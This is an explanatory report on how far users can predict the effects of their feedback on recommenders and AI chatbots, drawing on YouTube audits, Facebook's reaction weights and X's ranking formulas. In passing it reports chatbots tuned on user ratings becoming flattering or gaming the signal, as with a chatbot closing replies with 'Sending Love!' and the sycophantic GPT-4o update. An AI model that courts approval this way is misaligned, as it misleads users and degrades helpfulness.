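# Should people be able to predict what their feedback will do to an AI system?

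## Where a rating, a click or a remark goes

User feedback is information that users give, on purpose or not, about how well an AI system serves them. Recommenders and assistants collect most of the feedback discussed below. A recommender, such as the YouTube home page or the For You timeline on X, chooses and orders the posts, videos or songs a person sees. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write answers.

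Feedback is one of the few ways ordinary users can correct either product, so it matters whether they can tell what their feedback will do. Specialists have trouble with this too. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) drew on 95 papers about teaching language models from human feedback, and still thought it unclear how to collect and use such feedback efficiently and without bias, especially on subjective matters.

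### What counts as feedback

The most familiar form of feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found some way of giving feedback in 32 of them, most often this one. Assistants may also show two answers side by side and ask which is better, and many have a "regenerate" button that requests another answer to the same prompt. On video sites, people can press "Dislike" or "Not interested". YouTube lists both among its main signals, along with likes, subscriptions, searches, satisfaction surveys and watch history. A person may also mention a peanut allergy to an assistant, which then takes it into account weeks later. This uses memory, which is information an assistant keeps about a person and uses in later conversations without any change to the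 model itself.

Explicit feedback is a signal a person gives on purpose to judge an output, such as a thumb or "Not interested". Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system treats as a judgement though the person may not have meant it as one, such as watching a video to the end, rephrasing a question or regenerating an answer. The mention of a peanut allergy is neither, since the person wasn't judging anything, but it still changes later answers. Engineers sometimes use these terms differently. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a heart emoji an implicit signal, although users attach it to an answer deliberately, which makes it explicit by the definition above.

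People know when they have clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but they are much less likely to know when they have given implicit feedback, which they do often. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) went through 109 logged conversations message by message. They counted a message as negative feedback if it rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake (with or without a correction) or asked for something the answer had left out. In the everyday conversations from one collection, WildChat, 85 of the 86 messages they labelled from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback, and praise was rare. The labels involve judgement, and when two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement on whether a message was feedback at all was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

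People may not even control whether their implicit feedback counts for or against an answer. *WildReward* (2026) gives a rubric for converting follow-up messages into ratings from 1 to 5. It rates "Okay, next question." as neutral, a 3. But the rubric also allows a check of the previous answer, which can change the rating to a 4 if that answer was good or a 1 if it was wrong or unsafe.

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a group of recommender experts, treats a long comment or a purchase as a stronger sign of preference than a like. It classes likes as ambiguous, along with passive scrolling and clicking, so it does not treat explicit feedback as always the better evidence of what people want.

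### Four destinations

Feedback can have an immediate effect on the current conversation. A language model writes each answer based on the text so far, so when a person types "shorter, please", it affects the next answer, and the person can see whether it worked.

A signal can also go into a stored profile or memory. YouTube keeps a watch history, for example, and an assistant can remember a user's peanut allergy. The signal still affects the person who gave it, but later, when they may have forgotten giving it.

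The third destination is the training data of a shared model, where one person's judgement helps to shape answers for strangers. This is not always sensible. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. That preference is useful to know about this user, but it should not determine the recipe everyone else gets. The researchers used a language model to sort feedback from real conversations by whether it should apply to all future users who asked the same question, and the model classified only 47.9% that way. A human reviewer checked 165 of the classifications and found 86.1% of them correct. So roughly half of this feedback does not belong in a shared model's training data.

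The last destination is the company's product statistics. Companies commonly run A/B tests, in which they give a new version of a product to one random group of users, keep another group on the old version, and compare the results. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, typically with 10% of traffic in each group and results measured over a week. Counting a signal in these statistics doesn't train a model, but it can affect which model millions of people get.

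### How a recommender scores an item

Most recommenders optimize for some form of engagement, meaning what people do with an item in ordinary use, such as clicking, sharing or watching. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the usual sequence. A fast first stage selects a broad set of candidates, a ranking stage scores each one, and a final stage adjusts the list as a whole, for variety among other things. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which examined the code X released in 2025, reports that the first stage on X gathers about 1,700 posts each time a person opens the timeline.

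The score itself is a sum. For each post, a model predicts how likely this person is to reply, repost, like and so on. The system multiplies each prediction by a ranking weight, a number that fixes how much that reaction counts, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a like × chance of a like) + …

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives the weights in X's 2023-era system as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Under those weights, a post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.32. A second post, with a 40% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, scores 0.20 and ranks lower, even though the person is four times as likely to like it. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply counts 5.0. If the weight of a like had stayed the same, the first post would now score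 0.15 and rank below the second, even though the person had done nothing differently.

When someone presses "like", the like joins the history from which the system predicts what that person, and others, will do next. Those predictions go into the sum, so the like does not itself add 0.5 to anything. This is one reason a single like rarely has an effect that anyone can identify.

### How judgements change a model

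Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of which answers people liked or preferred. It needs a reward signal, which is a score for the model's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a cycle in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated answers more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Training usually combines several signals, for correctness, safety and whether users like the result, and their relative weights shape the final model.

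People cannot rate every answer that a model writes in training, so companies train a second model, a reward model, to predict how they would. Where the judgements are choices between two answers, a standard method gives each answer a score r and sets

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give each option an even chance of being chosen, and a 2-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. Nie and colleagues use this method with judgements mainly from trained annotators.

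Han and colleagues built a reward model from the hearts that ordinary users put on a chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The team assembled a million examples, raising the share of messages with hearts to a tenth, and trained a model to estimate the chance that an answer would receive a heart. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each prompt, and the team trained it on the one that scored best, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety also influencing the training. In a live test, users gave the new version 9.7% more hearts than the old one when hearts had a small weight in training, and 28% more when that weight was three times as large. The chatbot's tone became bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety slipped. When the team optimized too hard for hearts, it began ending messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Very few of the users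 who tapped a heart were probably asking for that.

### One thumbs-down

Suppose a person pastes a lease into ChatGPT, asks for a summary, and presses thumbs-down because the summary omits the notice period.

Pressing the rating button changes nothing in the conversation. It doesn't send a message, and OpenAI's help articles on training and data controls describe no effect on the answers that follow. A person who wants the notice period has to type a request for it.

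Ratings also have no documented effect on memory. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes memory and model training as separate settings, and the company connects ratings only with training. ChatGPT can save memories without being asked, so it may remember something about the lease, but that would be because of what the person typed.

A rating can go as far as training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the entire conversation that goes with a thumbs rating, here including the lease, may be used to train its models, even if the person has opted out of training. The person does not find out whether OpenAI used it or, if so, how the thumbs-down was interpreted, since the same button could be pressed over a missing clause, excessive length or an irritating tone. Ratings do sometimes become a reward signal, as they did in the flattering GPT-4o update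 of April 2025. They can also go unused. At Meta, Nie and colleagues experimented with a model that predicted thumbs-down reactions, but the only user signals they ended up using to choose training examples were thumbs-up and whether the person carried on chatting.

OpenAI also compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down totals when it tries a new model on a small share of users, so this thumbs-down may count slightly against whichever version wrote the summary.

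People who give a rating see none of this. Some of the products that Frik and colleagues examined acknowledged a rating with the words "feedback submitted", or just a check mark that faded away. When the researchers tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, participants disagreed about whether a thumb rating applied to the text on the screen or the whole feature.

### Five questions

Knowing what a piece of feedback will do means knowing whom it will affect, in which direction, how much, when, and whether anyone can undo it. Feedback counts as predictable here if an ordinary user, before giving it, can answer these five questions well enough that learning the full truth would not change their mind about giving it. This requires no technical knowledge. Typing "add the notice period" easily meets the standard, because the user knows that the request affects them, that it should add the clause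 within seconds, and that they can ask for the old version back. A user who gives the same summary a thumbs-down can answer almost none of the five questions.

"How much" is the hardest of the five questions, and it has two answers. One heart among a million training examples does almost nothing, but the decision to count hearts changed the manner of the whole chatbot. Telling people only that their own click hardly matters is accurate but leaves out the effect on others. Outside experts struggle with this question too. Bekavac and Mayer had X's code and still found 13 points where the running system depended on something missing from the release. For some components, they could establish what the code does but not how strongly it does it.

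Products differ widely in whether they let people undo their feedback. YouTube says in *Manage your recommendations & search results* that people can clear all their "Not interested" feedback. OpenAI promises that opting out keeps new conversations out of training, but doesn't say in that statement whether old ones can be removed from a model.

Predicting an effect is different from having it explained afterwards. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update was detailed, but it came a week after the release, too late to help users decide whether to rate a response. Prediction is also different from control. A YouTube user can clear their "Not interested" feedback without ever having understood what it did. A ChatGPT user who has read every help article can predict that a rating may send the conversation to training, but can't control how much weight it gets there.

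When people can't predict what their feedback will do, they guess. A folk theory is a person's informal account of how a system works, and it guides how they use the system. For example, someone may regenerate answers repeatedly because they believe this teaches the chatbot their taste, whether or not it does.

Contestability is the ability of people affected by a system to challenge what it does and get it changed. A complaint form does not provide contestability if nobody has to act on the complaints.

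Meaningful human oversight is supervision by people who understand a system well enough, and have enough power to change it, to affect what it does. Both are necessary, so giving supervisors a control is not enough if they don't know what it does.

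## YouTube's "Dislike" and "Not interested" buttons, and the written requests that followed

YouTube viewers who want to see less of something can press "Dislike", mark a recommendation "Not interested", choose "Don't recommend channel" or delete a video from their watch history. Outsiders can test the effect of these controls more easily than that of a thumbs-down in ChatGPT, because they can press a button and count what YouTube recommends afterwards. Two teams did this in 2022. One found that "Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, and the other found that it removed 88%.

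### Mozilla's volunteers

The larger study was Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022). Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers to install a browser extension, which for most of them added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations on YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, and the signal the button sent to YouTube depended on the group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. In a control group, the button did nothing. Random assignment matters because people who choose to block channels may differ in other ways from people who press "Dislike".

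Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 of the volunteers rejected at least one video, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person, and called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. For example, someone who had rejected a countdown of horror-film twist endings later got a countdown of horror-film opening scenes. Twenty-four research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and Mozilla trained a model on their judgements to estimate similarity in the rest of the 163 million pairs.

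In the pairs that the assistants judged, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%, all relative to the control group. The trade site Tubefilter (2022) reported some of the underlying rates, but described them as shares of participants, whereas Mozilla counted pairs. The rate of bad recommendations was 39% in the control group, 35% with either "Dislike" or "Not interested", and 28% with removal from the history.

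The 39% figure overstates how much of an ordinary feed was unwanted. The assistants mostly judged pairs that the model had picked to cover a wide range of likelihoods, so bad pairs were much more common in their sample than on YouTube. Across all pairs, the model estimated the control group's rate at about 2.3%.

"Don't recommend channel" is the only button with a label specific enough to check literally. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group came from the same channel as the rejected video, and that the button reduced this to about 0.1%. That is a large drop, but anyone who believed the label would have expected zero. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some people had gone back to a channel they had blocked, though it doubted that this explained every case.

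Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people about their experience. More than a third felt that the controls had no effect, according to *Investigation Shows That YouTube's User Controls are Ineffective*, published on DataEthics.eu, a site that one of the study's co-authors writes for. Some participants had started watching while logged out or through a VPN, according to Engadget's *YouTube's 'dislike' barely works, according to new study on recommendations*. In one case that Mozilla published, a participant removed a video from their history in December 2021 about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week and what it did to her bones. YouTube kept recommending similar medical stories for three months, and recommended the grandmother's story again within two months.

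According to 9to5Google, YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since that could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had ignored how YouTube's systems work. This is a reasonable objection to Mozilla's measure, which counts a similar video from any channel as a failure. Mozilla itself granted that a single press perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic from then on. But the reply also points to a problem with predictability, because "Not interested" could refer to the video, the channel or the subject, and a viewer who is tired of horror countdowns can't tell from the button which of these YouTube will act on.

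### Forty presses on one subject

The other team, Liu, Wu and Resnick, audited YouTube with automated accounts in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023). They set up 140 accounts in August 2022, and all but one ran successfully. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four subjects: the alt-right, antitheism (atheism that actively criticizes religion), the US political left or the US political right. Afterward, videos on the chosen subject made up between 20% and 37% of the top ten homepage recommendations, depending on the subject.

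Each account then repeated a single action 40 times. An account assigned to "Not interested" looked on its homepage for a video from a list of channels on its subject, pressed the button on the first one it found, and refreshed the page. If it found none, it only refreshed the page.

"Not interested" worked best, cutting the subject's share of the homepage by 88% on average. On accounts that only refreshed the page, the share didn't fall. The table compares these results with Mozilla's.

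| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the subject's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% on videos already watched, 30% on recommended ones |

The 88% is an average over four subjects, ranging from 64% for the political left to 100% for the alt-right. For each subject, the team had five accounts using "Not interested" and recorded ten homepage recommendations from each, so the 64% for the political left is a drop from 14 videos out of 50 to 5. It is clear enough that these recommendations fell, but with counts this small, a repeat could easily give a different percentage.

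None of the controls had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues suggest that these recommendations depend more on that video than on anything the person did before.

They also surveyed 300 American adults who had used YouTube, of whom 274 passed all the attention checks. After weighting the answers to match the age and gender of adult YouTube users in the US, they estimated that 44% of those users did not know "Not interested" existed. Only 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel". Almost everyone knew about "Dislike", which was much less effective than "Not interested" on the automated accounts. The placement of the buttons may be part of the reason, since "Not interested" is in a menu behind three dots. Mozilla compared volunteers who had its one-click button with others who had only YouTube's own controls. When the heaviest users of feedback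 were excluded, volunteers with the button gave 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, while the others gave 23.

### Why two careful studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the amount of feedback. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, on whatever subjects annoyed them, while the automated accounts rejected as many as forty on one subject within a few hours.

This may also explain why the two studies rank the buttons differently. "Don't recommend channel" has a definite effect from the first press, while "Not interested" may have a small effect that grows with repetition. If so, a person who rejects five unrelated videos gets more from blocking channels, but an account that rejects forty videos on one subject gets more from "Not interested", because new channels replace the blocked ones. After the automated accounts used "Don't recommend channel", nearly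 all the remaining videos on the subject came from channels they hadn't blocked, which fits this explanation. But neither team measured how the effect grows from one press to the next, so the explanation is untested, and the studies don't show what a single press does.

People also behave differently from scripts after they press the button. Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as usual, and some of them probably watched the kind of video they had rejected, which the automated accounts did not do. An experiment on TikTok suggests that this difference matters a good deal. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied one account's viewing history onto several new accounts, then had them behave differently for 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts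 that marked them "Not interested", which is 84.4% lower than for the accounts that kept watching.

The team then ran 15 longer tests, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the last stage, some accounts stopped pressing "Not interested" and watched videos on the subject again. The subject returned in 5 of the 15 runs, meaning that these accounts got significantly more of it than accounts that kept pressing. When the accounts had previously only skipped videos, it returned in 11 of the 15. These accounts watched every video on the subject that came up, so the tests don't show what a single lapse would do. Still, they establish that later watching can override an earlier "Not interested", which TikTok users have little reason to expect. As Kaplan and colleagues point out, a button can have a measurable effect and still disappoint the people who press it, so the audits with automated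 accounts don't prove the complaints wrong.

Mozilla counted recommendations in the sidebar as well as on the homepage, but this explains little of the gap, because the controls were only slightly more effective when Mozilla looked at the homepage separately. The sidebar could have mattered more, since the buttons had no effect there in the test with automated accounts. If three-quarters of the bad recommendations had been in the sidebar, a button that removed 88% of the rest would have removed only 22% overall.

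A technical detail may have lowered the "Not interested" result in particular. Mozilla explains in its notes on the experiment that the extension sent a "Dislike" whenever it couldn't send "Not interested". YouTube offers "Not interested" on recommendations but not in the video player, and Mozilla's button appeared in both places. Some of the "Not interested" group's feedback may therefore have been dislikes, which would help explain why the two results are so close, at 11% and 12%.

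Mozilla's figures are probably the better guide for someone who rejects a video now and then and carries on watching. The 88% is what a persistent person could achieve on the homepage if they stopped watching the subject altogether. Both sets of figures may be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reran earlier tests of TikTok after three years and found significant changes. Even small changes to the simulated users, such as slightly different interests, could alter the results.

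### Asking in words

Becca Ricks, a co-author of Mozilla's study, told Engadget in 2022 that platforms could ask people what they want instead of just watching what they do. Since late 2025, Instagram, YouTube and Threads have started asking.

Instagram's version is an editable list of topics called "Your Algorithm". The company launched it in the US on December 10, 2025 for Reels, its short videos (*Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). It extended the tool to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, and now offers it worldwide in English. People see an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. They can ask for more or less of each topic or type in new ones, and a change in one part of the app applies to the others. Some recommended posts carry a label, such as "From Running", that names the topic behind the recommendation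 and lets people adjust it right there. Net Influencer reported that by mid-2026 Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, was testing ways to turn the tool "from a setting to something that feels central".

Threads, Meta's competitor to X, lets people publicly request changes to their feeds. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a person writes a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. For example, someone who hasn't caught up on a TV series can use it to avoid posts about the show. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Meta launched the feature in the US, New Zealand, Australia and the UK. Users also get a notification about the three-day change, according to MediaPost's *Threads Users Can Now Personalize Their Feed With AI Prompts*.

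YouTube began testing custom feeds in November 2025 and widened the test in May 2026. A viewer types a description, such as guided meditations under ten minutes for unwinding after work, and gets a matching feed. 9to5Google reported that in the first version, a prompt would "update your existing Home feed recommendations". The custom feed is now separate from the ordinary Home feed, which is still available. According to YouTube's help page, a viewer can have one custom feed at a time, but Social Media Today reports that a later version of the test supports up to eight. The feature is still an experiment for signed-in viewers in the US.

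YouTube adds whatever people watch in a custom feed to their ordinary watch history, and says that this may influence the Home feed. So a viewer who temporarily asks for meditation videos during a bad week may keep getting them in the Home feed after deleting the request, because watching them counted as implicit feedback.

Nobody outside the companies appears to have published a test of whether these tools do what people ask. Kaplan and colleagues tested only buttons and skipping, but their method would also work for written requests. A researcher could copy an account several times, type "less sports betting" into some of the copies, and count the betting videos in each. Another writer at Social Media Today thinks that such tools mostly reassure people, who would rather scroll than adjust settings, and suspects that "Your Algorithm" is largely public relations. User satisfaction wouldn't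 show whether the tools work, since people can be pleased with settings that do nothing.

### Profiles that people can read

Before these products appeared, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues had proposed a more thorough change in a Google paper, *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022). Recommenders usually represent a person as a long list of numbers that the person couldn't interpret. The researchers proposed replacing the numbers with a short, plain description that the person could read and correct.

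The system would write a summary of the person's tastes, up to a maximum length, from their ratings and past behaviour, then choose recommendations using only that summary. In the paper's invented example, a film fan's summary includes a dislike of romantic comedies. The fan changes this to a liking for "more refined" ones, and *Roman Holiday* appears among the recommendations.

The word "only" would make the edits predictable. If the summary were one influence among many, someone could delete a sentence about horror films and still be shown them because of an old watch history. Instagram describes its list as a summary of the topics influencing recommendations, not as their sole basis. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, explains that several models choose the posts together, and that the models and the signals they use "change frequently". A person who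 removes a topic therefore can't be sure what other influences remain.

A written profile would also let people describe who they would like to become. Someone who watches celebrity gossip every night but wants to learn Spanish could say so in the profile, whereas a system that learns from behaviour would keep offering gossip. A longer profile captures more of a person's tastes but takes more effort to check. Radlinski and colleagues argue that people will check a profile only if doing so takes little effort and soon improves their recommendations.

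*SteerEval* (2026), which proposes a way to test whether people can steer recommenders through written profiles, reports that most earlier systems of this kind were about as accurate as conventional ones, and sometimes more accurate. But a system could predict someone's next film very well from their profile and still change its recommendations in the wrong way when they edit it.

Profiles written by software can also leave out what people dislike. The system in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) wrote profiles from people's reviews. It missed tastes that reviewers seldom mentioned, and because the average rating was 4 out of 5, most of the profiles contained only likes. People who press "Not interested" are trying to tell the system what they dislike, and they would usually have to add that to such a profile themselves.

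### What viewers can foresee

Written requests make it clearly easier to predict the direction of a change. A person who writes "Fewer horror countdowns" names the subject, while a person who presses "Not interested" has to hope that the system identifies which feature of the video put them off. The person who writes a request at least knows what they asked for, though the software could still get it wrong, for example by also removing reviews of horror films.

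All of these controls mainly affect the feeds of the people who use them, with some exceptions that users may not think of. Liu and colleagues warned that dislikes could push a creator's videos down in recommendations and reduce the creator's advertising income. A "Dear Algo" request can change a stranger's feed, but only if the stranger reposts it.

Threads is the best on timing because it tells people that the change will last three days. Instagram tells them only that recommendations "will adapt". The cookie-dough viewer could not have known when YouTube's buttons would have an effect, or whether they would have one at all.

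A "Dear Algo" request is also easy to undo, because it ends by itself after three days. People can reverse a choice in "Your Algorithm" by editing the topic again. YouTube viewers can rewrite a custom prompt, but to remove every trace they also have to clean up their watch history. People can clear feedback from the older "Not interested" buttons on purpose, but the TikTok experiment suggests that they may also cancel it by accident, just by watching.

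None of the companies tells people how much a control will change. A viewer who asks for less horror doesn't know whether they will get half as much or almost none, and the effect of pressing "Not interested" once is just as unclear. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting people type instructions for their feed and keep a log of them in their settings, with "up" and "down" controls beside each one. If "more posts about local politics" brought too many, the person could turn that instruction down, or change it months later. They still couldn't predict the size of the first change, but this would matter less because they could see which instruction had caused it and correct it.

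## Facebook's angry reaction and X's published ranking code

For about three years, Facebook counted an angry reaction in a post's favour, even though people could use it to object to the post. At first, the reaction counted five times as much as a like. YouTube's "Not interested" button may have little effect, but it at least works in the direction its label suggests.

### Five likes' worth of anger

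Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button in 2016: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking system counted each reaction as five likes, as Merrill and Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like", so the post must have made a stronger impression. People had also been posting less, and Facebook hoped the new buttons would reverse that. It told the news site Mashable at the time that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

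Facebook ranked posts with the kind of weighted sum described earlier, in which any reaction raised a post's score, including an angry one. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once suggested in a public reply to a user that people could press "angry" to show they disliked something. Anyone who followed this advice unknowingly made Facebook more likely to show them similar posts.

Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages. In 2018 it cut the weight of each reaction to four likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving the reactions different weights, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. In 2020, after research found that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut every reaction to one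 and a half likes. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, according to the company's data scientists, and were as active on Facebook as before. The change to the angry reaction may not explain the whole drop, because Facebook changed other weights in the same round. Until then, for example, a comment consisting of a single full stop had counted as much as 15 likes.

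Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, objected that the press had left out that "love" had the same extra weight and that people used it about 25 times as often. The figures support this. In a typical week, people pressed "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have come to about 2 billion points, compared with 55 billion for "love" and 63 billion for likes. Anger was therefore not the main influence on Facebook's feed. But angry reactions were concentrated on the worst posts, where they could still affect ranking. However many "love" reactions other posts received, someone who pressed "angry" to object to a post was helping to promote it, the opposite of what they expected.

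### X's formula, and what an angry reply does to it

Facebook's weights became public only through a leak, but Twitter, now X, released much of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023, along with the weights in its ranking formula. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major social media platform had done this before. Twitter had to publish the weights separately because it adjusted them too often to keep them in the code.

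With the weight of negative feedback added, the formula given earlier becomes

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 74 × P(negative feedback) + …

where P is the predicted chance of each reaction, and negative feedback includes choosing "not interested". Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the values from Twitter's repository. Reporting a post had a weight of −369.

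Suppose a man writes a furious reply to a stranger's post complaining about cyclists. The system learns that he replies to posts like this. If its estimate of his chance of replying to the next one rises by 5 percentage points, that post's score rises by 0.675 under these weights. A 10-point rise in the chance of a like would add only 0.05, and even a certain like would add no more than 0.5.

Choosing "not interested" would have had the opposite effect. A 1-point rise in the chance of negative feedback subtracts 0.74, enough to cancel the 5-point rise in the chance of a reply. The man had an effective way to object, but it was in a menu, while the reply box was right under the post. The sizes of these changes are invented for the example, since the formula doesn't show how far one reply moves a prediction.

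There is good evidence that something like this happened on X. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire about their values, such as tolerance and dominance, and installed a browser extension that collected both the posts from accounts they followed and the For You timeline that X chose for them. Posts from followed accounts tended to match people's stated values, while the posts that X was more likely to amplify tended to clash with them.

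Replies appear to be the main reason. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The researchers explain in Stuff that people like many posts they agree with, but often reply to posts that conflict with their values. Their For You timelines then resembled the posts they had replied to more than the ones they had liked. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the change.

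Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely settled that question in August 2026. Bier wrote that X had known that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", and that the prediction of replies had been the biggest reason people saw ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. Bier said that in July X had given the reply prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data for the reduction, and the reporter who wrote Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* had not noticed it in their own feed.

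The boost in the published code is also smaller than the one Bier described. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed reading of the August 2026 release, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes it four times as large. The addition applies only to original posts, and only when the poster and the viewer follow each other. The change lifts friends' posts above those of strangers. An angry reply to a stranger still trains the system to predict more replies, and that prediction counts in favour of similar posts.

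### What X released in 2026

X published new ranking code on January 20, 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, promised releases every four weeks with notes on the changes, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). This version named the weights without giving their values. For example, the formula in Mintlify's *Scoring and ranking* includes a term for the chance of a block and shows that its weight is negative, but not how large it is. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) and said such releases give a pretense of transparency.

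The August 13 release addressed part of that criticism. It included the weights, the model's configuration and the filters that remove posts, and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began offering users a file that shows whether its systems had labeled their account or posts, provided they had posted at least ten times in the past month.

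The system now makes about sixty predictions about the viewer for each post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, one of the lowest positive weights, while copying a post's link has a weight of 20 and reporting the post has a weight of −234. The table repeats the earlier example with the new numbers. The last row is only a rough comparison, because the 2026 code has separate weights for "not interested", mutes and blocks.

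| Change in the prediction | Effect on the score, 2023 | Effect on the score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like rises 10 points | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Chance of a reply rises 5 points | +0.675 | +0.25 (+1.00 for a mutual follower's original post) |
| Chance of "not interested" rises 1 point | −0.74 | −0.43 |

X then adjusts the sum to get the final score. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. It reduces the second post from the same author to 62.5% of its score and the third to about 44%, and it rearranges the top of the list for variety. JOPR also points out that X can store the scored posts for three minutes and reuse them when the viewer refreshes. Someone who presses "not interested" and immediately refreshes to see whether it worked may therefore see a list that X ranked before they pressed it.

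To predict the effect of a reply, a user would need to know how much it will change the model's predictions, and the published weights can't provide that. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, argues that the system's preferences now lie in what the model learned during training, which people can't see by reading the code. Earlier versions of the code had contained some visible preferences, such as measurements of how Republican and Democratic posts were doing. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published, as several Slashdot commenters complained. X has released much more since Bekavac and Mayer found 13 gaps in the 2025 code, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

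The numbers also go out of date quickly. Mick's early December 2026 post, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, traces the weight of "not interested" through the releases: −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and then −55.72. Its size grew 29% in under four months, while the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. A user who memorized the August table would already be wrong about the sizes of the weights, though not their signs.

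X users can now predict some effects of their feedback. Replying to a stranger's post tends to bring more posts like it, even if the reply is hostile, and choosing "not interested" tends to bring fewer. The effect falls mainly on the user's own feed and may take a few minutes to appear. Users still can't tell how large it will be or how far their later behaviour would reverse it. Judged by this report's five questions, this is a partial success, and X users can predict more than Facebook's users could in 2017.

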